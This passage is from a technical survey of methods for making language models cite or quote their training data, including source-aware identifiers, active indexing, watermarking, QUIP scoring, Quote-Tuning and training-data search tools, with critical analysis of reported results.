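Citation accuracy fell as the number of facts in the gold document rose, whether the model repeated identifiers or recited documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest this happens because one short identifier has to be linked to more facts. BioCite's documents are tiny, so accuracy may be even lower for web pages and scientific papers, which can contain hundreds of facts.

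Training on the extra copies would also take a lot of compute at the scale of a real pretraining collection. Khalifa and colleagues propose limiting the method to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when they gave only some of the invented people several varied biographies, the models also became much better at answering questions about people who had just one. If the same is true of identifiers, developers might not need to shuffle every document, but an identifier is an arbitrary string, and models may not learn it the way they learn a birthday or an employer.

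### Could the model be guessing from surnames?

Surnames in the identifiers give the model a shortcut. When asked about Nora Whitlock, it can infer that the right identifier probably contains "whi", and constrained decoding limits its choices to real identifiers. If the model were doing this, it would have learned little about where each fact came from.

Khalifa and colleagues tested for this shortcut by pairing withheld questions about people with the same surname and comparing the model's ten highest-ranked identifiers for each question. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of identifiers in both lists divided by the number of distinct identifiers across the two. The average was 0.08, which corresponds to between one and two shared identifiers out of ten. They concluded that the model relied mostly on the whole question.

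This is weak evidence. It rules out a model that uses only the surname, because such a model would give the same list both times. But a model could use the surname to narrow the choice and then pick more or less at random. The collection uses 557 surnames, and an average document mentions three people, so each surname occurs in roughly 540 documents. Two random lists of ten from those 540 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.01, so a low overlap is compatible with heavy use of the surname. The paper's examples also suggest that the model uses the surname. For two questions about people called West, five of the six top identifiers contain "wes".

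The comparison of placements is better evidence. Every placement used identifiers made from surnames, so a model that only guessed from the surname should have done about equally well with each. But the model cited withheld documents far better when the identifier followed every sentence than when it appeared only once. The surname may still have helped, but it was not enough by itself.

Random identifiers would be a more direct test. They would be unrelated to the names in the document, so the model could not build any part of them from the question. Any drop in accuracy would indicate how much the surnames had helped.

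Even with random identifiers, a model could take a subtler shortcut by linking each identifier to a person instead of a fact. Suppose the model has learned which documents mention Nora Whitlock but not what each one says about her. The collection has 408,000 facts and at most six per person, so it covers at least 68,000 people, who each appear in at most four or five documents on average. A model that had learned only who appears in each document would choose the right one roughly a quarter of the time, or more often if people appear in fewer documents. A score near that level would not show that the model had linked individual facts to their sources. A stricter test would ask for two facts about the same person from different documents and check whether the citation changes.

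### Watermarks for whole groups of documents

Developers can also mark sources during training without giving each document an identifier. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) were mainly concerned with intellectual property and wanted a model's output to carry a hidden mark showing whose data it drew on. Their method, WASA, gives each data provider a watermark of ten characters that most software does not display. Using six such characters allows about 60 million different watermarks.

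WASA puts the watermark into the fifth of a provider's sentences that are most distinctive of that provider, at a random position in each sentence. The random position means that the model practises predicting the watermark from openings of many different lengths, which avoids the main weakness of an identifier that always comes at the end. For a sequence with the word tokens $u_1, \dots, u_t$ before the watermark $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$, training maximises the usual score for predicting words plus a separate score for the watermark:

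$$L_{\text{wtm}} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \log P_w(w_j \mid u_1, \dots, u_t, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

The subscript in $P_w$ means that the model chooses only among the six watermark characters at these positions. During training in BioCite, the model instead chooses from the whole vocabulary when predicting the identifier.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues treated academic fields as providers. They took 50 watermarked sentences from each field, removed the watermarks, and had the model continue the text. They counted a watermark as correct if it matched the sentence's field. For comparison, they used the search formula BM25 to match Llama 2's output to a field.

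| Number of providers | WASA with GPT-2 | WASA with Llama 2 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.8% | 77.4% | 60.1% |
| 25 | 66.5% | 72.4% | 46.1% |
| 50 | 56.4% | 63.2% | 26.9% |

When the model produced the wrong watermark, it was nearly always a real one belonging to another provider. The watermarks were also hard to remove permanently. When the researchers stripped them from GPT-2's output and had the model regenerate them from the remaining text, accuracy was still 71.6%.

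The task is much easier than BioCite's. Choosing among ten research fields requires the model to recognise a subject and a style, much as CTRL's control codes did, and the prompts came from the model's training text. Wang and colleagues define the source of a text as the provider whose data it correlates with most, which does little to identify where a particular fact came from. They also excluded individual documents from the method because they thought a single document had too little data for the model to learn a watermark.

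## Citing from memory on real documents

BioCite's documents are short and formulaic, whereas web pages and scientific papers state facts in many forms, spread them over thousands of words and often repeat what other documents say. In a paper at ICLR 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can cite such documents from memory. When they only added titles to the documents, much as Khalifa and colleagues had added identifiers, a 7-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing about which scientific paper to cite. When they also trained it on generated questions and answers that used the titles, about a third of its citations to papers were right.

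### The documents and the questions

Their benchmark, CitePretrainBench, has a collection of about 390 million tokens and four sets of questions, each about a different part of the collection:

| Documents | Number | Average length | Questions about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles from 2019 | unclear | unclear | ASQA: factual questions that need long answers from several articles |
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 30,025 | 3,683 tokens | ELI5: requests on Reddit for a simple explanation |
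| Scientific papers from arXiv | 22,743 | 5,013 tokens | SciQAG: short questions, each about one paper |
| Fictional documents | 7,182 | 1,236 tokens | RepliQA: short questions, each about one document |

The published Wikipedia figures are identical to the Common Crawl figures, and the parts add up to about 46 million tokens less than the stated total, so the Wikipedia figures are probably a copying error.

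The RepliQA documents are the most useful for studying citation because they were made up after the models' original training had ended, so a model can't have learned these facts from some other web page.

Huang and colleagues chose titles as identifiers after a small experiment on the scientific papers. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on papers that ended with an identifier, then gave it a paper's text and checked whether it ranked the right identifier first. It did so for 53.3% of papers when the identifiers were titles, 32.0% when they were strings of topic keywords, and 2.0% when they were number codes built from clusters of similar documents. Tay and colleagues got their best results on a large collection with these number codes, but they also trained on questions paired with identifiers. Part of the titles' advantage comes from their meaning, since a model with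 no extra training could already match 9.7% of the papers to their titles.

On ASQA and ELI5, any supporting document counts as a correct citation, while on SciQAG and RepliQA only the gold document does, so 30% precision on ASQA is not equivalent to 30% on SciQAG. To score a long answer, GPT-4.1 splits it into claims, and a second model compares each claim with the most relevant 512-token segments of the cited documents.

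### Passive and active indexing

In passive indexing, the developer adds a document's title to the end of its text and relies on ordinary next-token training to link the two. Huang and colleagues did this for every chunk of 768 tokens. Active indexing keeps this text and adds two kinds of generated questions and answers.

Suppose the collection contains an invented document called *The Ambrey Light*:

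> The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874. Its builders used granite from the Corrow quarry, and keepers lived in the tower until 1983.

The first kind of generated text goes from source to fact, one document at a time. A language model lists the document's most important entities, such as the lighthouse, the quarry and the year 1874. For each of up to ten entities, the model writes questions that mention the entity and the document's title, and answers them in detail from the document. A program then corrects any titles the model shortened or garbled.

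The second kind goes from fact to source and combines several documents. A program picks a random chunk of *The Ambrey Light*, searches the collection for related chunks, and adds one to three of these to the first, each from a different document. A language model then writes an instruction that requires combining the chunks, without mentioning any documents. It also writes an answer that gives a title after every claim. The program discards the roughly 5% of examples with invalid titles.

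| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| Passive | The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874. Its builders used granite from the Corrow quarry, and keepers lived in the tower until 1983. **The Ambrey Light** |
| Active, source to fact | What did the Corrow quarry supply, according to **The Ambrey Light**? According to **The Ambrey Light**, it supplied the granite for the Ambrey lighthouse, which was first lit in 1874. |
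| Active, fact to source | How did builders on the northern coast use local stone? The Ambrey lighthouse, first lit in 1874, is made of granite from the Corrow quarry. **The Ambrey Light** The same quarry supplied the harbour wall at Senn. **Harbours of the Northern Coast** |

The source-to-fact questions helped even when the researchers used them alone, although the reversal curse suggests they would be useless for citation. Their word order may explain this. The question in the table mentions the quarry before the title, as several of the published examples do, so a model that learns to predict every token also gets some practice at going from the fact to the title.

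The source-to-fact text (1.28 billion tokens) and the fact-to-source text (1.47 billion) added 2.75 billion tokens in total, about seven times the size of the original collection. To save money, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write a first batch and trained smaller Qwen models to write the rest. The quality is uneven. In a published example about the film director Jack Arnold, one answer places the television western *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s, although it began in 1971. Another includes a paragraph about a date that the document does not give.

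The models were then instruction-tuned on 1,000 examples from each of five question sets (the four above and HotpotQA, another set based on Wikipedia). At test time, constrained decoding limited their citations to titles in the collection.

In the BioCite experiment, Khalifa and colleagues tested their model on documents it had never practised citing. Active indexing instead generates practice for every document, including those behind the test questions, so its scores do not show that a model can learn to cite some documents and then apply the skill to the rest. Passive indexing comes closer to testing this, and its scores are poor.

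### How often the citations were right

These are the precision scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training before instruction tuning | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after every fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Title after whole documents and sampled parts | 22.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
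| Active, source to fact only | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Active, fact to source only | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Active, both | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Repeating the identifier worked well in BioCite but barely helped on real documents. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to BioCite's rigid sentences. A real question often paraphrases a passage or combines several, so the model needs to recognise the fact in a form that never appeared next to the title.

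Active indexing helped on every set, and most of the gain came from the fact-to-source text. But even on SciQAG, the model's best set, two out of three citations were wrong.

The model's answers improved much less than its citations. On SciQAG, answer correctness went from 65.7 with passive indexing to 66.6 with active indexing, while citation precision rose by 30 points. The model seems to have learned which paper a question belongs to without learning much more of what the paper says. GPT-4.1 rated correctness, though, so the score may miss small improvements. On RepliQA, correctness rose from 24.8% to 31.9%. But the model that had never read the fictional documents scored 24.2%, so either some answers are easy to guess or the grading is lenient.

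Larger models cited better, but only with active indexing:

| Model | SciQAG, passive | SciQAG, active | RepliQA, passive | RepliQA, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 1.1% | 20.0% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2.4% | 32.6% | 2.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 2.3% | 34.8% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.8% | 13.2% | 1.8% | 13.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.6% | 39.3% | 1.9% | 36.2% |

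The Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the Qwen model with 14 billion on both sets, so size doesn't fully explain the results. Precision overstates the gap between the two Llama models on SciQAG. The smaller one cited the right paper for 32.8% of the questions, compared with 40.3% for the larger one, but it often cited wrong papers as well, which lowered its precision.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, with three worked examples in its input and no extra training. Its answers were much better than Qwen's, scoring 52.7 on ASQA compared with 27.6 for the actively indexed 7-billion-parameter model. But its citation precision was 23.0% on ASQA and 0.0% on both ELI5 and SciQAG.

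Those zeros are poor evidence about how well GPT-4.1 can cite. Unlike the Qwen models, it had no list of titles to choose from, and it had no access to the many ELI5 titles that were invented for the benchmark. The SciQAG titles are real, but GPT-4.1 got no credit for citing another paper that supported the answer. ASQA is the fairest test of the three, because Wikipedia's titles are public and any supporting article counts. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the Qwen model without indexing and worse than the one with active indexing.

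### Memorising a title and using it

Active indexing trained the models on about eight times as much text as passive indexing did, so the gains might have come from the extra training alone. Huang and colleagues checked this with models trained only on the RepliQA documents. They compared three ways to use the extra training: repeating the original documents and titles, adding paraphrased text with titles, and active indexing.

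Repetition did not help, and paraphrased text helped less than active indexing did. Precision under active indexing was still rising at the largest amount of generated text the researchers tried, about 16 times the size of the original documents.

The paraphrasing method works well for answering questions. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), it raised a Llama model's closed-book accuracy on a small collection from 39.5% to 56.2%, which is more than 80% of the improvement from retrieval. For citation, it matters that the generated text also gives the model practice at using the titles.

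It is hard to tell where the gains from more generated text would stop. In one experiment, *SPA* (2026), a study of adding knowledge to models, generated about 350 times as many tokens as its original text contained, far more than Huang and colleagues tried. But in *DKL* (2026), an eightfold increase in generated questions and answers improved the results by only 2.24%. Both studies scored answers rather than citations, which may need more or less generated text.

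A further test on RepliQA separated memorising a title from using it. The researchers gave each model different information about a document and recorded how often it ranked the right title first:

| What the model sees | Passive | Passive, with more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
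| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Only the last row resembles real use. Repetition almost tripled the model's ability to name a document from its full text, but its score in the last row fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning the model learned details of the training text that don't help with new questions. A fall that small could be chance on a test of at most 1,000 questions, and the right title reached the top ten slightly more often, in 22.4% of cases instead of 19.6%. The safer conclusion is that memorising whole documents didn't help the model cite them.

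Active indexing narrowed the gap but did not close it. The model could name 95.2% of the documents from their full text, but only 54.2% from its own answers. When it saw the correct answers instead, it named 66.4%, so about 12 points of the difference come from its answers. The right title was among the first ten for 88.4% of questions, so a system that showed readers ten titles would include the right one far more often than a system that showed only one.

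### Could the model be guessing from the titles?

Titles reveal more about a document than BioCite's identifiers did. The answer to a question about the Ambrey lighthouse is probably in a document with "Ambrey" in its title, so a model could cite that document without having learned anything from its text.

This kind of guessing works well on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, after instruction tuning but with no added training on the articles. It answered 34.7% of the questions correctly, while 59.6% of its citations were right, so it could evidently often name the article without knowing the answer. Such guessing also helps explain why the Qwen model reached 20.0% on ASQA without any indexing. The unindexed model reached only 0.9% on RepliQA, so being able to choose from a list of real titles is not enough there.

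To look for guessing after active indexing, the researchers used the model trained only on RepliQA. They turned each question and its answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, did the same for all 6,822 titles, and ranked the titles by similarity. If the right title came near the top, a model could plausibly guess it. They then divided the questions into four groups:

| How easy the title is to guess | Average rank of the right title | Citation precision |
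|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |
| All questions | 208 | 46.7% |

The titles did help, since precision was 16 points higher on the easy group than on the hardest. But precision on the hardest group was still 40.0%, and a model that only matched questions to titles by meaning would almost never cite the right document when 760 other titles were more similar to the question. This is good evidence that the model had learned links between facts and titles.

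The test's one weakness is that its similarity score comes from a separate, simpler model. Qwen may use connections between a question and a title that the score doesn't capture, so some "very hard" titles may be easier to guess than they look. Training on the same documents with shuffled titles would rule this out.

The overall precision of 46.7% is almost double the 24.4% in the main results, although the questions come from the same set and the model is the same size. Huang and colleagues do not isolate the cause. One possible cause is that the model in the title test was trained only on the RepliQA documents and chose among fewer than 7,000 titles, while the model in the main experiment was trained on the whole collection, which has more than 67,000 titles excluding Wikipedia. The model trained only on RepliQA may also have had more generated text per document, because those experiments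 used up to 16 times the original size and the main one stopped at seven.

One published error shows how a larger collection makes the task harder. Asked about the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, a model gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the correct source, a fictional document called *Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen*. A model trained only on RepliQA would not have had the Wikipedia title to choose from. If collection size explains most of the drop in precision, that is a bad sign for citation from memory in real pretraining, where a model would have to choose among millions or billions of documents.

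### Memory compared with retrieval

Huang and colleagues compared the actively indexed model with a retrieval system that read five documents before answering. To vary retrieval quality, they mixed results from a good neural search system with results from BM25, which did worse on this collection.

They also built two hybrids. The "joint" hybrid was trained further with retrieved documents in its input. It first states whether the documents are sufficient, then answers from the documents, memory or both. The "fallback" hybrid starts with ordinary retrieval and uses the joint model only when it judges the documents insufficient.

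The table gives the share of correct answers on RepliQA. With poor retrieval, only about one document in five came from the better search system.

| System | Poor retrieval | Good retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Retrieval only | 19.8% | 62.2% |
| Joint hybrid | 36.1% | 59.2% |
| Fallback hybrid | 32.9% | 62.5% |
| Perfect choice between memory and retrieval | 41.8% | 70.5% |

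With good retrieval, the model's memory added almost nothing. The fallback hybrid beat plain retrieval by 0.3 points and took much more training to build.

Poor retrieval is a weak baseline, so memory's better showing against it means less. The retrieval system scored 19.8%, below the 24.2% of the model that had never read the documents. Irrelevant documents apparently lowered its score, so it would have done better by ignoring them.

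The last row shows the score from always picking the better of the two answers, which no real system can do. With good retrieval, the fallback hybrid got 6.0% of the questions that only the memory model answered correctly, which made up 8.3% of all questions. The joint hybrid got 51.8% of them right, but it lost more by relying on its memory when the retrieved documents were correct. If the model could better judge when its memory is reliable, it could gain up to 8 points.

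### What the training costs

The longest training run took 320 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, or 80 hours on four of them. Passive indexing took 43 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes generating the extra text.

This is a modest amount of computation for a research project, but the collection was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in modern pretraining. If the requirements grew in proportion to the collection, one trillion tokens would require about seven trillion tokens of generated text and 820,000 GPU-hours for a model with only 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the method works near this scale.

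Using a cheaper model to write the fact-to-source examples also lowered citation precision. In an experiment with a Llama model on RepliQA, precision was 30.6% when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the examples and 25.3% when a small Qwen model wrote them, even though the Qwen model produced more text.

Training on a narrow collection can also damage what a model already knows. After Qwen models were trained on RepliQA alone, their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 32.2 with the plain documents, 54.3 with passive indexing and 26.5 with active indexing, for the same number of training tokens. Since perplexity rose even without indexing, much of the harm came from the narrow collection itself. Active indexing did the least damage, perhaps because its questions and answers are more varied than the documents.

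The researchers also fine-tuned these models on TriviaQA. They emphasise that the trained models scored about the same, between 49.2% and 51.2%. But the original model scored 56.0%, which is 4.8 to 6.8 points higher.

Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, tested a possible remedy while training models to answer questions about a document collection without retrieval. They first train a model to reconstruct the documents and then to answer questions about them. Finally, they merge the trained model with the original. In the simplest kind of merge, the new weights are

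$$\theta_R = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_{IA} - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_{IA}$ are the trained ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the change to keep. With $\lambda = 0.5$, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values.

Across eight combinations of models and datasets, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers by an average of 3.6 percentage points in accuracy on the collection and 12.1 in general ability. Kou and colleagues did not train their models to cite, and merging might weaken the links between facts and titles as well as the unwanted changes.

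### Other ways to store documents in a model

No independent team seems to have replicated these citation results. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discuss source-aware training and active indexing as ways to teach a model to cite its pretraining sources, but test neither. Their own design builds each predicted token partly from a few learned patterns, each tied to similar passages in the training data. It can link a single token to related passages, but they leave attributing whole answers to particular documents for future work.

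Other researchers have worked on adding documents faster. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that training a model separately on every new document is too slow for interactive use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) avoids this training by using a second network that reads a document and outputs an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the main model can use to answer questions about the document. A later method of this kind, *Doc-to-Atom* (2026), gave better answers than *Doc-to-LoRA* but still did noticeably worse than putting the document in the model's input.

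*Internalizer* (2026), one of these projects, trains a network to produce adapters that let the main model reproduce a document word for word. The researchers label each chunk of text with its document and position, and keep the labels when the model is in use because they expect later citation training to need them.

Other projects try to keep facts out of the weights. *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao et al., 2026) excludes the values of facts, such as the "1874" in the lighthouse sentence, from what the model learns to predict, and trains the model to look them up in a database instead. *Search From the Start* (2026) adds search queries and their results to the pretraining text just before names, dates and quantities, so the model learns to search at those points.

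*Co-LMLM* (2026) builds its database from the pretraining text. The system marks every fact in that text and stores its exact wording with a list of numbers that the model can use to find it. Each entry comes from a known place in a known document, so such a database could also store the source of each fact, and the model would not have to memorize the source.

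## Getting models to quote their training text

Even with active indexing, most of the citations in Huang and colleagues' main tests on scientific papers and fictional documents were wrong. Instead of naming a document, a model can quote a passage from it word for word. A program can then search the training collection for the passage, so the reader doesn't have to rely on the model's memory of titles. This requires a quick way to check whether text is a quotation, and a way to make models quote more than they normally do.

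### Measuring how much of an answer is quoted

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced the QUIP score, short for "quoted information precision". It is the share of a response's 25-character strings that also occur in a reference corpus such as Wikipedia:

$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C) = \frac{\text{25-character strings in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all 25-character strings in } Y}$$

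Here $Y$ is the response and $C$ is the corpus. Each string covers about five words, and a new one starts at every character, so the strings overlap.

Suppose the corpus consists of one sentence, "The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874." It has 44 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so it contains 44 − 25 + 1 = 20 strings. Three possible responses would score as follows:

| Response | Strings | Strings in the corpus | QUIP |
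|---|---|---|---|
| The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1874. | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| The Ambrey lighthouse was first lit in 1902. | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Keepers first lit the lamp at Ambrey in 1874. | 21 | 0 | 0% |

The second response gives the wrong date, but only its last four strings include the wrong digits. The third is true but scores zero because it uses different words. QUIP measures copying, which is only loosely related to accuracy.

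Weller and colleagues estimated that an ordinary lookup table of every 25-character string in Wikipedia would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. They instead used a Bloom filter, following *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023). A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, which each give a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up a string, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the string is not in the corpus. If all are 1, the string is almost certainly in the corpus, although other strings may have set the same bits.

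Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile, a large public training collection, takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. It wrongly reports a match about once in a thousand lookups. The filter doesn't store locations, so QUIP can show that a phrase occurs somewhere in Wikipedia but not which article it is in.

To calibrate the QUIP score, Weller and colleagues computed it for 1,000 Wikipedia articles, which averaged 99.9%, and 1,000 documents from the Pile, which averaged 17.0%, so a score in the high teens is unremarkable. They also checked 200 model answers by hand. About 20% of those scoring below 50% contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of those scoring above 75%. This doesn't prove that quoting makes answers more accurate, because models also quote more on popular subjects, which they tend to know better.

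### Asking a model to quote

The simplest way to get more quotation is to ask for it. Weller and colleagues added an instruction after each question, and the one that worked best was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." For datasets with short answers, the model also wrote an explanation, and the team scored only that. These are some of the results for ChatGPT:

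| Instruction after the question | QUIP, Natural Questions | QUIP, HotpotQA | QUIP, ELI5 | Correct answers, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 28.3% | 24.1% | 32.9% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 33.9% |
| "Here's a direct quote" from Wikipedia | 33.8% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 22.4% | 21.9% | 31.6% |
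| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 32.0% |

The best instruction raised QUIP by only two to four percentage points. Announcing a direct quote improved quoting less on all three datasets and lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by five points.

Among the prompts that discouraged quoting, asking for information from Reddit lowered the QUIP score more than forbidding Wikipedia did. Style may explain much of this, since a model imitating a forum post will use fewer stock encyclopedia phrases. QUIP doesn't distinguish recalled passages from phrases that any encyclopedia writer might have used.

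The other models improved by 5% to 105% of their original scores. Google's FLAN-T5 gained the most, rising from 14.9% to 30.6% on ELI5. Its original score was below the average for miscellaneous documents from the Pile. Small models gained nothing from the instruction, and a T5 model without instruction tuning barely responded to it.

The method also worked with other corpora. For questions about tax cases, overlap with the US tax code rose from 4.4% to 13.3%, and for questions based on medical abstracts, overlap with the PubMed database rose from 54.1% to 59.6%.

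A model could quote more and still answer incorrectly. When asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires, one model wrote "Only you can remember". Its explanation contained more text from Wikipedia with the instruction than without it, but the answer was still wrong. The explanation could not have improved the answer, because the model wrote the answer first.

### Reciting a passage before answering

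In an earlier method, from *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the model writes a passage from memory before it answers a question. Its prompt contains a few example questions, each with a passage that answers it. The model then answers the new question with the recalled passage in its input. It repeats both steps 20 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

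With five examples in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 25.8% without recitation to 28.7% with it. Some of the gain may come from voting over several answers, because the model without recitation answered only once. The comparison on HotpotQA is fairer because both methods used the same number of votes. Recitation scored 26.5% there, and step-by-step reasoning scored 23.7%.

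One variant comes close to citing from memory. The model first generates a "passage hint" (a Wikipedia article's title, the section headings and a paragraph number) and then recites that paragraph. Since ordinary training text usually leaves out this information, the team fine-tuned PaLM on generated questions paired with hints and passages. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 32.2%. But the hints were meant to make the recited passages more varied, and the accuracy score doesn't measure how often a hint pointed to the right paragraph.

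A recited passage does not always support the answer that follows it. Sun and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by checking whether each passage contained the correct answer and whether the model then gave it. In 33.6% of attempts, UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, recited a passage containing the answer and then answered correctly. In another 12.1%, it answered correctly although the passage did not contain the answer. So about a quarter of its correct answers followed a passage that didn't state them.

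### Training a model to quote

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote without being asked. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human ratings:

1. The model writes 32 answers to a question.
2. A program computes each answer's QUIP score against Wikipedia.
3. It looks for pairs of answers whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10% of the shorter one.
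4. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
5. The model then trains to prefer the answer with more quotation in each remaining pair.

Suppose a model has written four answers about the Ambrey lighthouse:

| Answer | QUIP | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 118 |
| B | 55% | 80 |
| C | 48% | 112 |
| D | 30% | 121 |

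B can't be in any pair because its score is too close to those of A and C, and it is much shorter than D. The other three pairs all qualify, and the program keeps A and C because their average of 55% is the highest. The less preferred answer therefore still contains a fair amount of quotation.

For the last step, Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, training minimises

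$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the answer with more quotation and $y_l$ is the one with less. The original model gives an answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the model in training gives it $\pi_\theta$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the model makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$ than it was originally. Nothing in the formula rewards a correct answer.

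The researchers chose the model's own answers over Wikipedia passages as the preferred answers, because quotations in the model's answers already fit the question and the surrounding text.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, then tested it on other questions from that set and on ELI5, which they had not used for training. Besides QUIP, they measured ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

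| Method | QUIP, Natural Questions | ROUGE-L, Natural Questions | QUIP, ELI5 | ROUGE-L, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 22.4% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| "According to" instruction | 36.2% | 22.9% | 28.0% | 18.3% |
| Most quoted of 32 answers | 50.4% | 23.3% | 37.6% | 18.7% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 24.2% | 41.4% | 18.3% |

Quote-Tuning increased quoting far more than the instruction did, and the increase carried over to the unfamiliar questions. It also beat generating 32 answers to every question and choosing the one with the most quotation, which takes much more computation for each user. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Starling gained between 10 and 15 points on Natural Questions. Llama 2's score on continuing the opening of a Wikipedia article rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

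Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answers stayed about as good or improved slightly, but ROUGE-L is a poor test of answer quality. The reference answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so a model that copies Wikipedia's wording will match them better even if its answers are no more accurate. On ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit, the model's answers matched them slightly less well.

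Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model also declined to answer a little more often. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, for example, it responded that it had no information. Its scores on four general tests, including school-level mathematics, fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

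Zhang and colleagues argue that readers have less to check when more of an answer is quoted. That is true only if the quotations are long, and the method doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many short ones. In one of their examples, the question is who has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The original model wrongly answered LeBron James. After training, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who "won the award a record six times", and the answer's QUIP score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%. The phrase about the record appears in Wikipedia and is long enough to count as a quotation, but it would also have counted after LeBron James's name, so a reader still has to check that the quoted pieces belong together.

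### Finding the documents that contain a quotation

QUIP cannot identify the source of a quotation, so a second tool has to find it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

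The search is fast because the tool has a presorted index, called a suffix array, of every position in the training text. The index orders the positions by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the model's response, the tool looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that order. The longest match has to be at one of the two neighbouring entries. The tool does this for every starting point in parallel and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then takes these steps:

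1. It keeps a number of matches equal to 5% of the response's length in tokens, or about 23 for a response of 458 tokens. It favours long matches with unusual words.
2. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
3. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how well they fit the question and the whole response.

Over 98 conversations, tracing a response took 4.5 seconds on average. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open one of the training documents containing the same words, read the surrounding text and follow a link to the original web page. The user can therefore check that the source exists and judge whether it supports the claim. The ranking of documents is less dependable. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

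A tool like this needs the complete training data, which most developers keep private. Marone and Van Durme suggested that these developers could publish a Bloom filter, which would let outsiders test for a quotation without giving them the text. *StarCoder* (2023) introduced an open model for writing code, along with both a filter and a full search index. A programmer can first test the model's output against the filter, which is built from 50-character strings, and then search the index for the source.

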